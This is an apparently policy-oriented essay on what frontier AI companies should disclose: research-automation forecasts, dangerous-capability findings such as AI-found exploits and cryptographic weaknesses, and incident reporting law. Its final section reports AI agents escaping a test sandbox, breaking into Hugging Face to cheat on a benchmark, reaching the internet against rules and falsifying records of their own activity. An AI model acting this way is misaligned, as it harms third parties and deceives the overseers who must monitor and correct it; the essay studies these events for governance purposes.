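OpenAI's best-known dates have been treated as both forecasts and goals. In autumn 2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called this a very specific prediction. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the second date as an aim, and OpenAI now calls the first a goal. The Institute for Progress cites Altman's statement and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as company leaders "estimating" that AI research will be fully automated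 by 2028. Amodei had said that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor. His wording is compatible with almost any probability, and a person can aim for a date while thinking it unlikely to be met.

### What OpenAI published in September 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's stated reason for publishing was that people need to understand "the likely future trajectory of frontier AI" to have a meaningful voice in how it develops.

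OpenAI released a good deal of evidence about the present, including how much its researchers use coding agents, how often the agents succeed, and how it measured both. It also warned that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with these figures. But it did not release a useful forecast. The post gives no probability that the automated researcher will arrive by March 2028 and does not explain how the measurements support that date. It also omits the computing plans behind the date and any record of how often OpenAI has missed earlier internal targets.

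Even the claim to have met the first goal is hard to check. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no required success rate and no limit on human help. In the six months before the post, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so this does not refute the claim. But a critic could accept every figure in the post and still think OpenAI declared success early, since OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result.

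OpenAI also wants a law requiring AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. It points to its policy blueprint, which it published on 2 June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). This tracking would help outsiders make their own forecasts, but it would record a company's current progress, not where the company expects to be in two years.

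The Institute for Progress also leaves out companies' own predicted dates and probabilities. It lists five categories of information that companies should share about the automation of AI research, from scaling laws to the division of computing power between tasks, so that outside experts can model the trends. A company's forecast is also evidence of what it believed when it made a decision, which outsiders cannot reconstruct from data. For predicting the trends themselves, the omission may do little harm, because an outside expert with good data may forecast better than a company with a product to sell.

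### What 1,324 employees told the government

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The software developer Simon Willison put the number of signatories at 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

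The statement begins its case with a forecast by the leading companies, which "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It gives no date, probability or evidence for this, and the Institute for Progress complained that it lacked specific justification for any of its main claims. Readers therefore had to treat the signatures as the evidence, and they could naturally infer that the signatories had seen what was coming and wanted a way to slow it down.

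How much the signatures prove depends on why people signed. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, rejected the suggestion that signatories were hyping their products or trying to capture their regulators, and wrote that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He is probably right, but people can sincerely hold a view that isn't based on confidential evidence. Someone who already expects AI to transform the world is more likely to take a job at an AI company. The statement also came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so some signatories may have been reacting to public news.

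Most of the signatories were not defying their employers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. They were a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These low shares are weak evidence that other employees disagreed, since many never see a training run and others may have agreed but not bothered to sign.

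The signatories' comments are more informative than their number. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list on the first day, when 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left comments. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

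All four work inside frontier companies. They all believe rapid automation is likely enough to prepare for, but they disagree about how urgent the problem is and whether slowing down would help. So inside knowledge may well lead people to take a possibility seriously, but it does not settle which policy to adopt. This is roughly what one would expect from Dahl's distinction between empirical and value judgments, and it is a reason against leaving the decision to insiders.

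The Institute for Progress cites a forecast from a simple METR model that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032, four years after the companies' date. The companies may have seen evidence that METR has not, may mean something less by automation, or may be optimistic about their own work. These explanations have very different implications for policy, and the public cannot tell from a date alone which apply.

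Lawmakers have taken up the idea anyway. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state frontier AI laws called on the companies to work together on pacing. They cited public reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies as grounds for alarm. Neither the legislators nor anyone who disagreed with them could have used a forecast that a company had kept private.

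### An experiment with dates

Kokotajlo and Ball assume that people would deliberate differently if they knew what was coming. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar assumption on 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group's text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another's said 2030 and the third's said 2060. The control group received no date.

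All participants then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) explains that they also reported how confident they were in these estimates, how much they worried about losing work, and whether they supported various policies, such as more funding for AI research. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) lists three other policies: a universal basic income, limits on automation, and money for retraining.

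Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss or support for basic income, limits or retraining. When they pooled the three groups, reading one of the texts raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change people's policy preferences. When the groups were analyzed separately, only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about losing jobs. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, people who read that text worried more about the coming decade than people who read that the technology might arrive in 2026. The researchers suspect that readers did not believe the earlier date.

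If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the experiment could easily have missed a shift smaller than five or six percentage points on a yes-or-no question. It is still good evidence that giving people a forecast year attributed to unnamed experts does little to change what they want done about jobs. That is a reason to doubt that publishing dates will rouse the public.

Menon and Zhang's study is much weaker evidence about what developers know. Participants did not read any company's account of its own systems or see any data behind the forecast dates, and the texts they read were about employment, not catastrophe. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how a forecast's credibility affects people's reactions, and evidence from inside a company might change that credibility. Participants also answered immediately, whereas citizens' panels give people days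 to question witnesses.

How much the date in a forecast matters also depends on the policy question. Someone may favour retraining whether the jobs disappear in 2030 or 2060, but a legislature deciding when an inspection agency must be ready has to consider the date.

### What Exxon expected

A company can make good forecasts and contradict them in public, as Exxon did with global warming. Its scientists had warned executives since at least 1977 that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet disastrously. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 of the company's internal documents and 72 scientific papers that the company's staff had written or co-written. It found 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the temperatures later observed.

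Ten of the 16 projections, or 63%, were consistent with the warming that followed. If each graph or table counts only once, the share is ten of 12, or 83%. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as independent academic and government models. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and anything below zero is worse than assuming no change. The 16 projections averaged 67%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

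One graph came from forecasting that Exxon's corporate planning department ran in 1981, and it reached managers the next year in a briefing marked proprietary. The graph scored 82%. Yet in 2000 Lee Raymond, chief executive of what was by then ExxonMobil, wrote that people did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

The Exxon case is not a straightforward argument for publishing forecasts, because the public already had access to good ones. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did, and five of the 12 company documents containing projections were published papers. But most people did not know that a company casting doubt on climate models had its own models that agreed with them. Knowing this would have mainly helped people contest what the company said, which is the second half of the democratic-relevance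 test.

(Two of the three authors have also given expert input to lawsuits against the industry, and they could study only the documents that had come to light. Other researchers can at least repeat the comparison.)

Secrecy could do more damage in AI than it did in Exxon's case, because no university or government laboratory has evidence equal to the AI companies'. But the accuracy of Exxon's forecasts is no reason to trust the dates AI companies predict. Exxon's scientists were applying well-understood physics to the atmosphere, while AI companies are extrapolating trends a few years old and predicting what they themselves will do.

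### Are forecasts marketing or guesswork?

Exxon's projections were bad for its business, whereas a prediction of rapid progress can be very good for an AI company's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. A sceptic can fairly suspect that the dates AI companies give publicly are advertising, and that any forecasts that aren't advertising are guesses.

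Publishing the reasoning largely answers the second complaint, as one outside forecast shows. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project extend METR's trend and adjust it for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own contribution to research. They admit that data support only some of their assumptions and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which readers can change. One of them, Eli Lifland, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

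The group also reported that its new dates were three to five years later than those of its previous model, mainly because it had improved its methods. The forecast is guesswork, and sceptics can cite much of it, including its range of nearly sixty years, as reason for doubt. But other people can examine and correct it, and the wide range is useful to a legislature that might otherwise plan for a single year.

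Forecasts that serve as marketing are harder to deal with. Stating probabilities helps because outsiders can score them, whereas they can't score an aim. A single miss proves little, since something with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. But a company that gives an 80% chance to each of ten milestones should expect to reach about eight. If the milestones were independent, an accurate forecaster would reach four or fewer less than 1% of the time. In practice, one delay tends to cause others, so judging a company fairly would require a longer record than this calculation implies.

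A company could still choose easy milestones, define them loosely, or show the public a more exciting forecast than the one it gives its board. The first two problems are manageable if the company has to set the definition and the pass mark in advance, which OpenAI did not do when it described an intern. For the third, an outside assessor could compare the published forecast with the one the company uses to plan its spending. That use also partly answers the complaint about guesswork, because a guess that a company relies on to order billions of dollars' worth of chips is serious enough for a legislature to see.

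Publishing forecasts might also speed up a race by telling rivals how close a competitor thinks it is to a new capability. The Institute for Progress considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable for most information about trends, except details of new breakthroughs, because the leading companies in the United States and China probably know it already. A company can give the odds of reaching a capability without explaining how it expects to get there.

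### The two tests applied

A forecast passes the democratic-relevance test if it gives probabilities for capabilities that would call for a collective response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature can set up an inspection agency now at a cost of 4 units, and that the agency would prevent 20 units of harm if an automated AI researcher arrives by March 2028. The agency is worth having if the chance of arrival is above 20%, so legislators who put it at 10% will wait. If the company has good private reasons to put it at 60%, the expected harm from waiting is 12 units, and disclosure would save the public an expected 8 units after the cost of the agency. If the company puts it at 15%, disclosure would not change the decision, though legislators could not know that beforehand.

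OpenAI's announced aim is compatible with both figures. Legislators would also need the main reasons behind the company's figure, to judge whether to believe it, and the company's past forecasts, to hold the company to account. They would need the chip orders or the details of a training method only if there were no other way to check the forecast.

Under the consumer test, the useful forecasts are mostly about products. A hospital about to sign a three-year contract would like to know whether a better or cheaper model is due in the spring. That could easily change its decision, but it has little to do with how frontier AI should be governed. An automated AI researcher may never be for sale. A subscriber might cancel because she objects to a company's trying to build one, but she only needs to know the company's public goal to do that. She may object just as much whether the company puts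 its chance of success at 15% or 60%, but the difference could decide whether the legislature sets up the agency.

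## Findings that a model has a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability finding, unlike a forecast, is about a model that already exists, though often only inside the company that made it. To find out whether a model can hack, for example, researchers ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and write a program that exploits the flaw. They run the program to see if it works, repeat the exercise many times, and count the successes. One success shows that the model has the ability, but failures are harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

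A finding that a model has a dangerous capability has several parts, which a company can publish or withhold separately. A public can need some of them without needing the rest.

| Part of the finding | A public decision that could turn on it |
|---|---|
| That the ability exists | Whether to respond at all |
| How strong it is | How fast to act, and how much to spend |
| How sure the company is | Whether to act now or pay for more tests first |
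| How the company tested for it | Whether to accept companies' own tests or require outside ones |
| Who is exposed | Whom to help first |
| What protects them | Whether the law should require stronger safeguards |
| The method | Hardly any |

A legislature does not need to know the method, meaning the steps someone would follow to do the harm, such as the code of an exploit. It can pay to repair water companies' software without knowing how to break into it. The resources the discovery took do matter, and a company can disclose them without revealing the method. If the discovery took a large team, an unreleased model and millions of dollars of computing power, few others will repeat it soon. If a student could have made it with a cheap subscription, rules that bind only the largest companies will not help much.

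### What Anthropic published about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was already using internally and believed "could reshape cybersecurity". It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it had formed with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but did not put the model on general sale. It wanted members to be able to repair important software before attackers had anything comparable, and it committed $100 million in credits for using the model.

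Anthropic told the public a good deal about the model. It reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) across critical infrastructure, and it published a long account of how the model finds, reproduces and repairs them. It also released a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model that it was not selling commercially.

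A website called Mythos compares how well two models could exploit the Firefox browser in a test. Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. If the two models had about the same number of attempts, that is a ninetyfold increase. A legislature might find the speed of the change more useful than the count, since it suggests that defences planned for one generation of models may be inadequate for the next.

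Anthropic withheld the model from nearly everyone, and outsiders could not count the thousands of flaws for themselves, because publishing a list of unrepaired flaws would show attackers what to target. But Yaabot, a technology site, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute confirmed the model's abilities in its own tests, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on the company's word.

The blog post *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*, by cyberwarrior76, reports that draft documents about the model leaked eleven days before the announcement. In them, Anthropic warned that the model could set off attacks faster than defenders could handle. The blogger thinks the leak forced the company to speak sooner. Either way, the public first heard of the danger because somebody at Anthropic made a mistake.

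Governments first responded with warnings. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told leaders and company boards to prepare for AI-powered attacks within months. The warning named no AI company, though NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* noted that industry discussion had focused on Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others had issued a similar warning in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they gave organisations only months to prepare and pointed to hospitals and water treatment plants. These warnings can't all be credited to one model card, but the people the agencies warned had already been able to read about the danger for themselves.

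The announcement also revealed that Anthropic had chosen who would get a head start on repairing their software, a decision that a government might have expected to make. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect is sensible, but it favours a cloud company over a waterworks that serves one town. A legislature might prefer a different order, or want to pay for the waterworks to have access too. It could not have considered either option if Anthropic had helped its partners in secret.

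### Disclosing that, but not how

Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation would require companies to disclose much less than Anthropic published. A company would only have to announce early, possibly anonymously, that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The announcement would reveal little that a competitor could copy.

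On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI announced this before releasing the model broadly, so people could still object.

For Mythos, the proposal's main advantage would have been timing. Its deadline is counted from when the company first sees the ability, so Anthropic would probably have announced the news before any leak. But an announcement saying only that some model could find and exploit software flaws would have been easy to ignore, because Opus 4.6 could occasionally do that too. The comparison with Opus 4.6 showed that something had changed.

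Another weakness of the proposal is that each company's safety plan determines what it must announce. A company can make fewer announcements by raising its thresholds, and it does not have to announce anything about a danger that its plan omits.

### A warning without a name

In December the American government and two AI companies carried out a fairly clean test of the proposal, presumably without meaning to. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects the government's own, said in a joint statement with two other federal offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, much as in Kokotajlo and Ball's anonymous version of the proposal.

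Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They still did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

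The fact alone was useful because it gave anyone who runs old encryption a reason to replace it sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to make their own switch in several years, and moved it up to the first half of 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, told organisations to switch faster and promised a tighter timetable.

But the anonymous version confused people. On 30 November, Anthropic had published papers describing a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NSA's silence left it unclear whether its warning concerned those papers. It did not, and the difference matters because a flaw in the old standards is a reason to adopt the new ones quickly,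 while a flaw in the new standards would be a reason to hesitate before adopting them.

Readers also couldn't tell how urgent the warning was. The NSA said in an advisory that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat", according to the software developer Tsai (2026), who quotes it in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. On the same day, the NSA said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, but they suggest different budgets for the response. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and called the matter urgent. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) contrasts him with Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, who thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings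 spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly.

The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was "broken". He added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. The best general attack on such a curve takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose a discovery cut this to 2^100. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, because the new attack would be about 270 million times faster than the best general attack. But a computer that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to carry it out. If the discovery cut the number to 2^60, the same computer would need about one second. The word "weaknesses" in the joint statement could describe either case.

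Without more information, people guessed. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), traces some of the early panic to misreadings of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that the companies had startling results they had not disclosed. Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply. By the end of the week, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) was quoting an American official who assured people that they "don't need to hoard food". Soghoian worries that a rushed replacement of encryption costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems, so an organisation that overestimates the urgency also does damage.

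### What would help an attacker?

The companies have a serious reason for saying so little. Anyone who has the method can use it, and even someone who knows only which algorithm is weak can direct their own AI model at it. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

The democratic-relevance test measures only the benefit of disclosure, so whoever applies it has to subtract the danger separately for each part of the finding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do the public 100 units of harm. Naming the vulnerable algorithm would raise the chance of an attack by 4 percentage points, adding 4 units of expected harm, but it would prevent 10 units because owners would replace the right systems first. Publishing the method of attack would bring 5 units of benefit, because outsiders could check it and look for related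 weaknesses, but it would raise the chance of an attack by 30 points, adding 30 units of expected harm. The public should then want the algorithm named but the method withheld. Once owners had replaced nine-tenths of the vulnerable systems, an attack would do only 10 units of harm. Publishing the method would then add only 3 units of expected harm, less than its benefit of 5, so the public should want it published.

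Nobody outside knows the real figures, and naming the algorithm may have been more dangerous than releasing them, but it was hard to tell people what to replace without naming it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that widely protect websites. From the methods singled out, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA, also widely used to encrypt web traffic, might still do as a stopgap. He may be wrong, and some attackers will waste effort because they cannot be sure. But a foreign intelligence agency can interpret the guidance as well as he can, while the people who run the computers at a small hospital are the most likely to miss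 the hint.

Delay can also do harm, even if nobody can exploit the weakness yet. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so a medical record sent during the delay may be readable in ten years.

That makes the missing dates important. The companies say that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and reported them "promptly", so the delay could have been a day or a few months. Without dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies and the government told people soon enough. A date might hint at which model was used, but it would hardly help anyone break a cipher. People could use the dates to contest a decision, and a policy of disclosing that a discovery was made, but not how, does not justify withholding them.

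Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Soghoian notes that the NSA's codebreaking successes are among its most closely guarded secrets, and that only people with access to classified information can say whether it already knew of these weaknesses. The American government decides whether to reveal security flaws it finds through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. He argues that this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. That seems right even if every choice made in December was wise, because an agency that reads other people's messages has its own reason to keep such flaws secret.

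### Who can confirm a finding

Some findings are easy to prove. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. Neither affects any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents, and the other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to check, because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone can see whether it recovers the key.

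A company would not have to hand over its code to demonstrate an attack like that. An outsider could create a new key, give the company only the public half, and ask for a forged signature. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, so an expert has to examine the mathematics. Even with a computer-checked proof, somebody must confirm that the theorem matches the claim. The official statements imply that the weaknesses announced in December are not yet practical to exploit. If so, an expert probably needs to check those too.

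The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break, has such readers. Anthropic gave several of them its lattice results on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the papers, explained which standards the attack concerned. The attack needed a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were themselves far beyond practical reach, and the assessment recommended continuing the move to the new standards. The two-week delay gave the group time to assess independently how worried people should be, which readers of the December warnings could not determine.

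The lattice attack was harmless for now, so publishing it carried little risk, and we shouldn't expect the same openness about a dangerous attack. But a panel could examine a secret method and publish only its judgment of how strong the attack is and how confident it is in that judgment. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy. If so, experts already have access to the findings and lack only permission to speak publicly.

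A British official offered a partial substitute. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms, but he said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security". That remark conveyed the strength of the finding better than anything in the companies' statement, and it seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

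The confirmation is limited because Whitehouse did not claim that British experts had reproduced the discovery. He said that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about why the details were secret should go to the NSA. Still, a second government had risked its reputation by supporting the claim, and it has less to gain than the companies do from making their models sound powerful.

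Confirming that the discovery was valid did not settle what Britain should do. The NCSC advised urgent action but did not change its timetable, so British organisations still have until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish about three and a half years earlier. There may be a good explanation for the gap, since public bodies move slowly and about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. But a member of Parliament cannot tell whether 2030 is too late just from knowing that the discovery is valid. She also needs at least a range for how soon an attack could become practical.

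Britain's position was already weaker than it had been in April. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the American government would get to review frontier models. A company can have good reasons to refuse, such as keeping an unreleased model secure, and a refusal is not evidence that the model is dangerous. But Britain loses the chance to choose its own tests. A company's testers may not try the attack that most worries a British hospital, and a ministry that knows only their results cannot tell whether a reassuring score reflects a safe model or an easy test. It must then rely on the company or on the American government, as the NCSC did in December.

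### The bank customer's interest

Dangerous capabilities matter to individuals as well as legislatures. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* explains that encryption protects bank logins, calls, chats and home Wi-Fi. Almost everyone therefore has a personal stake in whether it works. The warning also called for a private decision from some people. Tsai quotes a report that within hours, four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year each sent 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure kinds of address. For the wallets' owners, the existence of a weakness and the algorithms it affected plainly passed the consumer test.

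Most people had less to decide. Whitehouse said that the public should not worry about their bank accounts, and that anyone who used reputable services and devices with automatic updates would get the better protection without doing anything. A customer might reasonably ask whether her bank has switched to the new standards, and change banks if it has not. She can act on that fact about her bank without knowing how strong the attack is, how the companies tested for it, or when they found it.

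The consumer test picks out even less information in the Mythos case, because hardly anyone could buy the model and the useful advice to everyone else was to install updates. A patient whose hospital runs vulnerable software has as much at stake as any bank customer, but she didn't choose the software and can't repair it. She depends on the people who decide which hospitals get help, and they need to know how quickly the danger is growing and which hospitals it threatens.

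## Incident records: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

When a company tests whether a model can hack, it learns what the model can do on request. In July 2026, during such a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers without being asked to, and OpenAI took nine days to realise it. Much about the attack has since become public, but this information is of little help in estimating how often models do such things unasked.

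### From the attack to the explanation

The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. It ran the models in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they left it. On 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and the attack continued until 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were trying to cheat on the test.

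Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it told the public that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was behind the attack (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its systems. They connected this activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

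The announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later OpenAI said the more capable model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By then Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) had reported pressure for a fuller account. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

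### Did anyone have to report it?

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident", which all three define in the same words. An event qualifies if it is one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
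- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

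The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, which leaves only the deception category. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each of that category's conditions. The models had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, which looks deceptive, but they may simply have used every means they could find. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they did.

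The exception for tests probably did not apply, because ExploitGym was meant to provoke hacking of assigned software, not an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, since a great deal would have to happen between this break-in and one that kills 50 people, and they concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

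California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, agreed. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Pho (2026) reported the remark for the news site Mission Local in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The office later told the site that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

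Snow spoke 16 days before the two reports came out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had researched how to falsify the records of their own activity. About 7% of the records examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small. This is much better evidence of deception than outsiders had in July. It does not settle whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and California may still be right. But the case more or less fits Arnold and Llerena's earlier complaint that companies and officials often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions without the information that a report is supposed to provide.

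In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and think the state still has to ensure that it is told enough about serious incidents. Congress could repeat California's mistake. Two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of listed events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happen outside "structured testing". The bill might therefore not have required a report of the attack its sponsors cited.

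A legal duty to report the July attack would have added little, because OpenAI had already told the public more than California's law requires companies to tell the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that a company has 15 days from discovering an incident to report its date and nature and whether it was associated with a frontier model. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report.

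A duty to report earlier events might have been more useful. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents passing messages through an internal service and reaching the internet against the rules. If the law had covered that event, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen around 10 June, a month before the attack. The state might have done nothing with the report, but somebody outside OpenAI could at least have asked whether the tests should continue.

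### What outsiders asked, and what they learned

Arnold and Llerena collected the questions that people outside OpenAI were asking in July, several of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. These people wanted to know how hard the safeguards had been to defeat, what pressures had pushed the models towards cheating, how quickly OpenAI had noticed, and whether there had been earlier signs. The August reports answered some of these questions much better than others.

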